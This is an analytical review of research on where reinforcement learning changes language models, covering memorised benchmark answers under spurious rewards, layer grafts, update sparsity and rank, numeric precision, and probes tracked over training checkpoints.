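Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that RL improves Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 even when the reward is random, depends only on format, or favours wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems in pretraining, and that RL with these rewards makes the models more likely to give answers they had memorised.

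Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the layers where this happens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first checked for memorisation by giving the model only the beginning of each problem. On MATH-500 and Minerva, the model could often complete the problem and give the answer. After RL, its completions were much better on the problems it had previously got wrong and now got right. They did not clearly improve on LiveMathBench, a newer set that should not have leaked into the training data. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of memorisation on any of the sets.

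They also tracked perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the problem. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The Qwen result is consistent with a shortcut from problem to stored answer but doesn't prove one, because perplexity on the answers would also fall if the model had learned to solve more of the problems.

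Yan and colleagues call a problem "leaked" if the model got it wrong before RL and right after, and "stable" if it was right both times. They propose that the MLPs in layers 18 to 20, out of 28, trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and that layers 21 and up adapt the activations to it. Part of their evidence comes from copying activations from the RL model into the base model, one layer at a time. (Elsewhere, the paper says the activations were copied between leaked and stable problems.) Copying MLP activations restored more accuracy than copying attention activations, and recovery stayed high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply.

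Recovery is high at every layer up to 20, so it is only weak evidence for singling out layers 18 to 20. Other measurements also point to these layers, since the model's processing of leaked and stable problems differs most there, and a probe distinguishes the two kinds best at layer 20. But leaked problems are also likely to be harder, since the base model failed them, so the probe may be detecting difficulty.

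The paper's main example shows how hard it is to tell from a model's activations whether it recalled an answer from memory. The problem gives −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, rewrites the solution as a < x < b, and asks for a + b. Yan and colleagues convert the activations at each layer into token probabilities, and find an early signal at layer 19 and a strong push towards the correct answer, 4, from the MLP at layer 23. They call this retrieval. However, the printed solution correctly derives a = −1 and b = 5 before adding them, so the model could have computed the 4. In a failed attempt, the same MLPs push towards 4 although the model answers 3. The model had failed to add 1 to the upper bound, leaving b = 4, so 4 was already in its working for an unrelated reason.

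### Putting the old weights back

The paper's best evidence comes from changing the weights. Yan and colleagues restored the base model's MLP weights in a few layers of the RL model, which can show what training contributed. They also did the reverse, a small version of a layer graft, by keeping the RL weights in only a few layers. The table gives accuracy on leaked problems, with dashes where the text gives no figure.

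| Where the RL weights are | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (base model) | 78 | 50 |
| Everywhere (RL model) | 98 | 88 |
| Everywhere except the MLPs in layers 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| Everywhere except the MLPs in layers 21–22 | 92 | 78 |
| Only in layers 18–20 | – | 42 |
| Only in layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
| Only in layers 18–22 | – | 46 |

Restoring the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 removes 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 (60%) and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva (42%). If every layer contributed equally and the contributions added up, three of the 28 layers would account for about 11% of the gain. So these MLPs seem to contribute more than an equal share.

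It is less clear whether the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 matter more than their neighbours. Restoring layers 21 and 22 removes 30% of the gain on MATH-500 and 26% on Minerva. Per layer, that is 15% and 13%, compared with 20% and 14% for layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues don't report restoring three MLPs elsewhere in the network, so the important region could be wider than they propose. The reported percentages are whole, even numbers, so each test set may also contain only about 50 problems. If so, the results of restoring the two groups of layers differ by three problems on MATH-500.

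The RL changes in layers 18 to 22 are not sufficient to produce the accuracy gain. Keeping the RL weights only in those layers leaves Minerva accuracy at 46%, below the base model's 50%, a recovery fraction of −0.11. The gain may depend on changes in other layers, or layers trained together may work badly when combined with base-model layers. Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as triggered in layers 18 to 20 but "partially distributed". Replacing those layers with random weights cut MATH-500 accuracy to 34%, but that mostly shows that the model needs working layers there.

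The base scores in the table are puzzling because the base model solves 78% of the leaked problems from MATH-500, although leaked problems are by definition ones it fails. Differences in sampling or grading may explain this, but they would also mean that some of these problems were borderline, so that any change to the weights could change the outcome. Answers to stable problems hardly changed under the same resets, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary reasoning doesn't rely on these layers. But stable problems may be easier and therefore harder to disrupt. LiveMathBench is a better control, because accuracy on its problems that went from wrong to right stayed at 70% under every reset. On that benchmark, however, the stable problems were more sensitive to the resets.

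Tests on other models only partly confirm this location. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which also has 28 layers, restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced the number of leaked problems solved from 15 of 38 to 1. Qwen3-8B also shows signs of memorisation, but patching it produced no peak in the middle layers, and the results were more like Llama's.

Yan and colleagues tried to disable the shortcut. They used a probe at layer 19 to flag problems the model may have memorised, then halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer on those problems. The probe flagged nothing in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy there didn't change. The model may not have memorised those problems, or the probe may have missed them only because they look different from MATH-500. On 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only after RL, the probe flagged 79 and the intervention made 19 answers wrong again. The other 109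 stayed correct, so most of the gain either doesn't depend on those neurons or can survive when their activity is halved.

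## Which weights and layers carry the gain

Yan and colleagues restored the pre-RL weights in a few layers they had already identified. Other researchers start with the whole update, the difference between the model's weights before and after RL, and ask how much of it the gain requires. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL changes only about 5 to 30% of a model's weights, but that these are spread across nearly every matrix of every layer.

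### Sparsity and rank

The sparsity of an update is the share of weights that stay the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / total number of weights)

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions along which it can change a matrix's output. An update can be sparse without having a low rank, or the reverse. Here are two possible updates to a matrix of nine weights, written row by row in hundredths:

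A = (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3)

B = (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6), (3, 6, 9)

Update A changes three of the nine weights, so its sparsity is 67%. None of its rows is a combination of the others, so it has the maximum rank, 3. Update B changes every weight, so its sparsity is 0%, but each row is a multiple of the first, so its rank is 1. For any input, B can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the output.

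Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Among the on-policy runs, the unchanged share was 68.5% for DeepSeekMath's GRPO model, 80.8% for a model trained with PPO, and 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model trained for over 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

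In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the update matrices averaged 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum rank. The updates were similarly sparse across layers and matrix types, except that the small normalisation layers hardly changed. The researchers infer that reproducing the trained model would require updating every layer.

The high rank is less informative than it sounds. An update that makes unrelated changes to a random 5% of the entries in a large matrix will almost certainly have full rank. Rank also counts every independent direction equally, however small its effect.

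### Training only the weights that changed

To test whether the changed weights are sufficient, Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model twice. In the first run, every weight could change. In the second, they started from the same model and used the same data and settings, but froze every weight that had not changed in the first run. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also scores intermediate steps.

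The restricted models scored at least as well as the fully trained ones. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and the fully trained one 69.8%. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% over five tests and the fully trained one 40.3%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that freezing the other weights did harm. The two models' weights also matched closely. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights differed by no more than 0.00001, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. With both methods, all of the weights matched to within 0.0001.

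The match at the looser tolerance is weak evidence, because RL moves weights very little. The usual optimisers change a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a common learning rate for RL is 0.000001. A weight would need about 100 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. Many weights in the original model would therefore pass the same test.

The experiment is also limited evidence about where the gain is located, because the frozen weights are exactly those that the first run barely moved, so freezing them should make little difference. The right weights also couldn't have been chosen without doing the full run first. A more demanding test would pick the weights before training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this using the structure of the original matrices. Training only small weights outside each matrix's main directions closely followed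 the path of full RL, while training only the weights most important to those directions did markedly worse. The gain therefore doesn't seem to need the exact set of weights that one run changed, though some sets are clearly better than others.

Different runs tend to change some of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They suggest that RL updates are sparse mainly because the training text is close to what the model would already write, so the model needs little adjustment to learn from it. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, or the limit on gradient size, had little effect on sparsity.

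Supervised training usually uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning. This difference is already a problem for the comparisons by Park's and Shi's groups, and it could also explain part of the contrast.

### What number precision hides

Zhu and colleagues argue that the sparsity is mostly a surface effect. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, from about 0.000004 near 0.0005 to about 0.00012 near 0.02. If training changes a weight by much less than half the gap, the stored value stays the same.

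A fixed tolerance can also miss changes in small weights. A weight near 0.0005 can move by two gaps between adjacent storable values, or about 1.5% of its size, and still count as unchanged under Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. On that measure, RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged and supervised training left 0.6 to 18.8%. RL still changed a smaller share of weights than supervised training, but that share was not always small. Two long RL runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of them ProRL, changed more than 60% of its weights.

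They explain the pattern with a theory of three "gates":

1. The first gate limits each update. On-policy training changes the model's predictions only slightly per step, and this in turn limits how far the weights can move. Zhu and colleagues argue that this holds even for algorithms with no explicit penalty for drifting.
2. The second gate steers the update. Pretraining has given each matrix a few principal directions, along which it amplifies its input most. According to the theory, RL avoids these and moves the weights in directions of low curvature, where a given movement disturbs the model's predictions less.
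3. The third gate is number precision. In weights outside the preferred regions, changes are often too small for bfloat16 to record, so an uneven update looks like a sparse one.

There is good evidence for the third gate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and others, who found that it mostly disappears when the model stores its weights in the more precise float32 format, with no improvement in performance. Zhu and colleagues add that precision can't be the only cause, because common RL software does its running calculations in float32, where tiny changes can add up. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 would cross the rounding threshold after about 60 steps in the same direction. A weight that still looks unchanged after hundreds of steps must have received small or conflicting updates.

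The evidence for the second gate is less conclusive. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in either. In one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. This overlap is moderate, though they call it highly consistent. If each run changes 60% of a matrix, a ratio of 0.58 means that 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, while chance would give 60%. Maps of the changed weights do show clear stripes along certain rows and columns, which random scatter wouldn't produce.

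Part of the overlap may come from rounding. Small weights need a much smaller update to change visibly, and every run from the same starting model begins with the same small weights. The chance figures don't account for this. Rounding could also help explain why visible changes tend not to occur in the weights most important to the principal directions, since those weights are probably larger than average. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the matrices without changing the model's behaviour, and the overlap disappeared. They take this as evidence that the structure of the matrices guides the update, but rotation also changes which weights are small. Repeating the comparison in float32, or only among weights of similar size, would separate the two explanations.

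They also found that RL rotates the principal directions less than supervised training does. Rounding is unlikely to explain this difference, but the size of the updates might. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that supervised and distillation updates were 10 to 100 times as large as RL updates, so a fair test of steering would compare updates of equal size.

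### One direction in every matrix

*On Predictability* reports that a very simple part of the update can reproduce most of RL's effect. Its method splits each matrix's update by singular value decomposition, as Wang and colleagues did when looking for their cue, and keeps only the strongest part:

ΔW⁽¹⁾ = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

It then scales this rank-1 part to match the full update's overall size and adds the result to the base model. Models built this way reached an average of 99.17% of the RL models' reasoning performance. Tests covered several RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. Other single directions from the same updates did worse, and the weaker the direction, the worse the result. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more directions.

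The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but the 99% seems to be a ratio of total scores. The paper defines relative accuracy as the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, which ignores the base model's score. If RL raises a score from 60% to 80% and the rank-1 model gets 79.2%, its relative accuracy is 99%, but it recovers 96% of the gain. If the base model had started at 78%, the same relative accuracy would mean recovering only 60% of the gain. The gains in these experiments were often large, so the real recovery is probably high, but 99% overstates it.

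This result can be true even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates have nearly full rank. An update with one part of strength 10 and 1,000 parts of strength 0.1 has rank 1,001, but the first part makes up 91% of its squared size. Rounding can also turn a low-rank update into a high-rank one. Update B is dense and has rank 1, but if storage lost every change below 0.03, the saved checkpoint would show a partly sparse update of rank 3, with these rows in hundredths: (0, 0, 3), (0, 4, 6), (3, 6, 9).

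Measurements on real updates show a similar mixture of a few strong directions and a long tail. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Foresee*, from largely the same team as *On Predictability*, computed the effective rank, which is high when many directions have similar strengths:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

For RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, the effective rank of the update averaged 2,754, but the strongest 1% of directions held 88.5% of the update's size. Across four model sizes, that share ranged from 78% to 89%.

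The same measurements suggest that the rank-1 experiment amplified the strongest direction as well as isolating it. That direction had only 20 to 33% of the full update's size. If the updates in *On Predictability* were similar, scaling the direction up to full size made it three to five times as strong as it was after RL. The best results came at about 70% of full size, which would still be two to three and a half times its strength after RL. So the strongest direction, when amplified, is enough to produce most of the improvement, but the RL model itself may rely on many weaker directions that have similar effects. *On Predictability* provides some support for this, because several of the other strong directions also improved reasoning substantially on their own.

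The strongest direction of the update is different from the principal directions that Zhu and colleagues discuss, which belong to the original weights. RL could therefore avoid those principal directions and still concentrate its update on one new direction. A rank-1 update can change many weights and layers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 8,200 numbers to describe but generally changes all 16.8 million weights. The experiment makes such a change to matrices throughout the network, whereas Wang and colleagues' edit to promote the "Okay" cue changed only one matrix.

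### Moving part of the update into the base model

To find out which layers matter, Cai and colleagues copied trained weights into the base model within a sliding window of up to 17 neighbouring layers. In each test they replaced either the MLP weights or the attention weights in the window, left the other weights unchanged, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over four runs.

MLP updates helped more than attention updates. Windows centred in the middle of the network helped more than windows at other positions, so the location of the update matters. Restoring the base model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, had almost no effect on the trained model's accuracy.

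The main curve comes from a model trained by on-policy distillation rather than RL. In this method, the model generates its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger model supplies a training signal for every token. The stronger model was usually the RL-trained version of the same base model. Cai and colleagues report that RL updates show a highly consistent pattern across layers.

The method can't locate the gain precisely. A full window covers almost half of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B-Base, the model used for the main curve. The windows at the bottom are shorter. The first contains only nine layers, which would lower its effect even if every layer contributed equally. The windows at the top are full-sized, so the smaller gains there are better evidence that the last layers contribute less.

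Cai and colleagues found that RL made relatively large weight changes in the bottom and top layers, but adding those layers' updates to the base model helped least. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The size of a feature change may also be a poor guide, since Du and colleagues found that features changed most near the output.

### Thirds of a vision-language model

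Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, ran a similar test on models that answer questions about images. They used three published training recipes, each with a supervised stage followed by RL. They divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds and built every combination of supervised and RL thirds. For each combination, the table gives a score for "alignment" and a score for mathematics problems without images. Alignment requires the right answer both from an image and from a description of it in words.

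| Thirds taken from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 78 | 46 / 60 | 56 / 81 |
| Early | 57 / 73 | 56 / 79 | 56 / 85 |
| Middle | 58 / 80 | 52 / 56 | 60 / 86 |
| Late | 58 / 73 | 50 / 64 | 58 / 84 |
| Early and middle | 63 / 78 | 50 / 64 | 58 / 84 |
| Early and late | 55 / 73 | 57 / 72 | 51 / 88 |
| Middle and late | 59 / 81 | 51 / 61 | 59 / 85 |
| All | 61 / 78 | 54 / 62 | 59 / 88 |

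Li and colleagues conclude that RL's consistent and transferable improvements lie in the middle and late layers. Only that combination raised both scores in all three recipes. But the early and middle thirds together came close, raising five of the six scores and leaving one unchanged. On average, taking only the early third from the RL model raised the alignment score by 4 points, the same as taking the middle and late thirds. It raised the mathematics score by 6 points, compared with 2.7 for the middle and late thirds. The 6-point average depends heavily on a 19-point increase in MMR1, where the complete RL model gained only 2.

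The scores are whole numbers, so each test may have had only about 100 questions. Most of the differences would then be within the noise. With gains this small and seven combinations to compare, one combination could easily look consistent by luck.

Li and colleagues then repeated RL with one third of the layers frozen at a time, to test whether the gain can arise without changes to those layers. With all layers trainable, RL raised the alignment score from 21 to 29 and the mathematics score from 26 to 34. With the late third frozen, the alignment score rose only to 27, losing a quarter of the gain, while the mathematics score still reached 34. The alignment and mathematics scores were 29 and 38 with the middle third frozen, and 31 and 36 with the early third frozen.

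These results don't support the paper's claim that preventing changes to the late layers eliminates the improvement. They suggest that RL can produce most of the gain with any one third of the layers frozen, perhaps by making useful changes in the others. But freezing layers during training can't show which layers an ordinary RL run relies on, because the model can adapt to the freeze.

### Grafts chosen by comparing representations

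Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, looked for regions narrower than a third of the network by comparing the models' activations. They measured how similar the activations were at different points in a model, then used a method from brain research to place those points along a single axis. They looked for layers whose position on this axis differed between a base model and its reasoning-trained version. In each of six sets of models, they chose one continuous span covering 15 to 35% of the layers.

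They then copied all the weights in that span from the reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned model of the same design, without further training. Such models can already follow instructions, so better formatting was less likely to be mistaken for better reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH-500, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025.

The control grafts were as wide as the chosen span but came from other positions. On average, those that didn't overlap it lowered accuracy. The chosen span did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. It also did better than equally wide spans centred on the largest weight changes, another sign that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it contributes to the gain.

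The chosen grafts preserved 91.9% of the recipient's correct solutions, compared with 82.2% for grafts that didn't overlap the span. With the chosen grafts, the recipient also solved 18.1% of the problems it had failed, compared with 10.0% with the others. Lee and colleagues had used the 87 problems to help choose the spans, so they also tested the grafts on the other 413 problems in MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1 point in the sixth.

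This is good evidence that some spans transfer better than others, but much weaker evidence about RL. The donors in the Qwen and Llama sets were trained by distillation. Only the three Ministral donors were trained with RL, and they also had supervised training and preference optimisation. In those three sets, the grafts gave a net gain of about 5 to 11 correct answers out of 147, while grafts elsewhere gave a net loss. The gain for the largest model could be due to chance.

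The graft may also do something other than transfer the donor's improvement. On the 413 held-out problems, two of the three Ministral donors scored below their recipients, so they had no improvement to transfer. The Ministral grafts also solved some AIME problems that neither the donor nor the recipient had solved. Perhaps the new layers combine usefully with the recipient's other layers, or make the recipient write longer solutions. The chosen grafts did lengthen answers on average, but forcing the original models to continue writing didn't consistently produce the same gains.

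A successful graft isn't enough to locate a skill. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues copied six layers from a medical model into the general model it was trained from. The general model's score on medical questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. But when they replaced the same six layers in the medical model with the general model's, the medical model's score didn't fall. The six layers could supply much of the improvement, yet the medical model didn't depend on them, as expected if components are redundant. Lee and colleagues report no reverse graft for the reasoning models, so it is unclear whether those models depend on the spans that transferred well.

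### A training signal spread across the layers

If only a few layers could help raise the reward, their weights should receive most of the training signal. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, using rank-32 LoRA adapters in each of the 28 layers, and measured this signal as the average size of the adapters' gradients. The 30% of layers with the largest gradients received 35.7% of the total, only slightly more than an equal share. The strongest signal, in a middle layer, was 2.17 times the weakest.

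Sawant contrasts this with *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (2024), which found that 30% of layers carried more than 80% of the signal in supervised training. He didn't run supervised training on the same model and data, so some of the difference may come from the setup.

Sawant then tested whether giving more capacity to the layers with the strongest signal would help. He raised the rank of some layers to as much as 40 and cut others to as little as 20, keeping the total rank constant. This gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 74.5% when every layer had rank 32. Assigning the unequal ranks to layers at random gave 67.5%, and the untrained model scored 66.0%. Sawant suggests that layers with a weak signal still do necessary work, such as formatting the answer or keeping numbers precise, and that reducing their capacity harms this work.

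The flat gradient is reasonable evidence against the idea that RL trains only a few layers, at least in this model. The evidence that cutting capacity hurts performance is much weaker. The 4.5-point gap is nine problems out of 200, from one training run per condition, and Sawant calls the result preliminary. It also fits poorly with a 2025 report by Schulman, cited by Zhu and colleagues, in which LoRA of rank 1 could match full training in RL, so a rank of 20 should leave plenty of capacity.

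Gradients also don't directly measure which layers produce the gain. When Sawant assigned adapter ranks at random, layers with larger adapters received larger gradients (correlation 0.97), so the measurement depends partly on the adapter setup. The usual optimisers also adjust for gradient size, so a layer with half the gradient may still change by about as much. And a layer can change a great deal without affecting accuracy, as Cai and colleagues found near the top and bottom of the network. Similar gradients across layers are therefore compatible with their finding that the middle layers contribute most.

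## Probes followed through training

Measurements of weights and gradients show where training changes a model, but not whether the model gains information it lacked before. RL might give the model new information, such as a clearer internal signal that a step in a calculation is wrong, or it might only change what the model writes in response to information it already had. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have trained probes on a series of checkpoints. If RL works by building better internal signals, those signals should become easier for probes to detect as the model's score rises, although probes can't show whether the model uses them.

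### Scoring a probe over time

Some of these studies report a probe's accuracy or a correlation. Others use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a positive example > score of a negative example)

Suppose a probe for mistakes gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two flawed solutions, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two sound ones. The flawed solution scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC, which is the share of such pairs ranked correctly, is 0.75. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common mistakes are.

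An experimenter can train a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether the information is still readable at all, or keep using a probe trained at the start to test whether it is still readable in the same way. If the original probe gets worse and the new ones don't, reinforcement learning has probably changed how the model represents the information without removing it.

### Planted mistakes in arithmetic

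In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, at 13 RL checkpoints from step 200 to step 2,600. They took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and introduced a mistake into an early step of each solution by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or rescaling a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. They trained probes to distinguish the model's activations on altered solutions from those on clean ones. The main probe used activations from layer 11 of 16, at a number in a later step that depended on the altered one.

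When the mistake was an added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. Each value has a 95% interval of about ±0.044, so chance alone would typically spread 13 independent estimates over a range of about 0.075. The observed range of 0.042 therefore gives no sign of change. The other mistakes gave ranges of 0.032 and 0.033. The rescaled results are slightly less clear, with an R² of 0.345. If that R² is for a straight line fitted to the 13 checkpoints, the trend would pass the usual significance test on its own, but not after correcting for testing three kinds of mistake.

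The probe detects something that the model computes, because it does no better than chance on the token embeddings that enter the first layer or when given only the norm of the activation vector. In a follow-up with five checkpoints, the AUROC peaked at 0.983 in layer 6 and varied there by only 0.008 across checkpoints. This is weak evidence of stability because a score that high has almost no room to rise.

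Bangera and Gupta also trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It reached 0.93 at the answer token but was near chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RL changes the output but not the internal representation of arithmetic mistakes. The result at the reasoning steps supports their conclusion, since the probe should have detected a sharper signal for mistakes there. The 0.93 is harder to interpret, because a slight but consistent change in how the model ends its solutions could produce it.

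This training run may have been too mild to change much. Accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The first checkpoint is also late. In Du and colleagues' run on a different model, most of the strengthening of features had happened by step 50, and a similar early change would not be visible here. The results cover only one model and one kind of arithmetic.

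The probes were probably short of data as well. Each used 256 inputs, but the main analysis had only about 174 solutions. In the follow-up, which had about 208 solutions, the AUROC at the same layer and position rose to 0.933. Such a large rise from 34 more solutions suggests that the main probes measured the signal poorly, so they could have missed a modest improvement in it.

### Readable, but in a different place

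Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained to detect mistakes in the base model should keep working on later RL checkpoints, which would make retraining it unnecessary. Their results don't test this, because they seem to have trained new probes at each checkpoint. Other work suggests that probes get worse during training if they aren't retrained.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. They tested checkpoints of an Olmo-3-7B model that Ai2 had trained with GRPO on programming. A probe trained on the base model read the right task 86.4% of the time at the start and 71.4% at the end. Refitting the probe raised the final figure to 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss. This suggests that RL had changed how the model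 encodes the pairs.

It is less clear whether RL also destroyed some of the information. The refitted probe's decline is statistically significant in this comparison, but the paper also reports that a refitted probe showed no trend on the same training run. With ten pairs to remember, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, a drop of about twice the standard error for 300 trials. If the probe that showed no trend is the better guide, RL harmed the model's use of its information more than the information itself.

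*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) similarly found that after GRPO, probes could still distinguish reasoning problems from factual recall, but the direction that separated them had changed substantially. A steering direction computed before RL may therefore no longer be the right one afterwards.

However, a probed direction can keep its effect on the output through post-training. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gave released models long sequences from simple random processes with hidden states, and trained probes to read which hidden state the process was likely to be in. Steering along the probed directions changed the models' predictions after post-training as it had before.

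Supervised fine-tuning seems to change this kind of information more than RL does. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested four public versions of OLMo-2-7B on a name-matching task. The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials, and failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at the supervised stage and then levelled off. Studies that begin with an instruction-tuned model may therefore find stable representations partly because an earlier stage has already changed them.

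### A case where RL changes what probes can read

Some properties become easier or harder to read from a model's activations during training. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO and refitted probes for problem difficulty after every step. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, a much larger gain than in the OLMo-2-1B run.

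Lugoloobi and Russell used two sets of difficulty ratings, one based on people's results on AMC competition problems and the other on language models' results on GSM8K. Before RL, the best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings and 0.45 with the model-based ones. During training, the correlation with the human ratings stayed stable or rose, particularly in the middle layers, while the correlation with the model-based ratings fell by up to 50% in most early and middle layers. They suggest that RL strengthens a stable signal of difficulty and overwrites a noisy one.

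The two sets also contain different problems, which may explain the contrast regardless of who rated them. As the model gets better at GSM8K's easier problems, the remaining differences in difficulty may affect it less. Rating the same problems both ways would distinguish between these explanations.

After removing the steady trend over training, Lugoloobi and Russell found that the model was more accurate at checkpoints where the probe for human-rated difficulty performed better. The relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats checkpoints as independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their weights, so the p-value overstates the evidence. They also had only one run. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that everything a model represents is as stable as its signal for planted mistakes.

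### Learning Tic-Tac-Toe

In a small game, experimenters can work out every concept that a good player might use and then look for each one. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to choose the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe, which has 5,478 reachable positions.

When forced to use the answer format, the untrained models chose a best move 0.4 to 8.0% of the time, while the best trained versions did so 27 to 76% of the time. Learning the answer format therefore can't explain most of the gain.

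Learning to make legal moves might explain much of the improvement. The forced format didn't prevent illegal moves, and the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B named a legal one only 11.7% of the time. The task numbers X's squares 1 to 9 and O's 10 to 18, an unusual code that the model first had to learn. A player who picked legal moves at random would find a best move 76% of the time when at most two moves were legal, and 39% of the time when at least five were. The trained Qwen model scored 83% and 64%. It had learned to choose better than chance, but its margin over chance was much smaller than its overall rise from 8% to 76%. The trained Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% on positions with at least five legal moves, below the 39% for random legal play.

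The improvement carried over to complete games, in which an illegal or unreadable move loses. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B forfeited 121 of 160 games this way, and the trained model forfeited none of 154. The trained model also did about as well on positions left out of training as on those it trained on, so it hadn't just memorised the answers.

Nagar and Tan then examined the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning and its move. The table compares two of their measures in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, before and after RL. The first is how well each property separates the boards on a map of the activations. The second is the AUROC of probes on the raw activations. For symmetry, the second measure instead compares how similar the activations are for related and unrelated boards.

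| Property of the board | Separation on the map (F) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a threat to block | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 11 → 39 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Same board after rotation or reflection | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Probes can read the same information from the model before and after RL, although on the map RL seems to reorganise the middle layers around the stage of the game. Turn and stage are perfectly readable from the start, as expected, since the prompt contains them. Strategic situations are only moderately readable before RL and no more so after it. Probes on the other two models showed the same pattern for turn and strategy.

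Nagar and Tan argue from these results that the model relies more on cues in the prompt and doesn't develop strategic concepts. The probes support the claim about strategic concepts only for the moment before the model starts to write. The model might still work out a threat during its written reasoning, which they didn't probe. Its choice of moves gives some independent support for the claim. On pairs of rotated or reflected boards with one best move each, the model chose matching moves only about 60% of the time, although a perfect player would always do so.

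### What a map of activations can show

The reorganisation rests on a method called t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a flat map so that points with similar activations tend to land near each other. Nagar and Tan applied it to activations that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed. They then took the map's main axis and calculated:

F = variance between the group averages / variance within the groups

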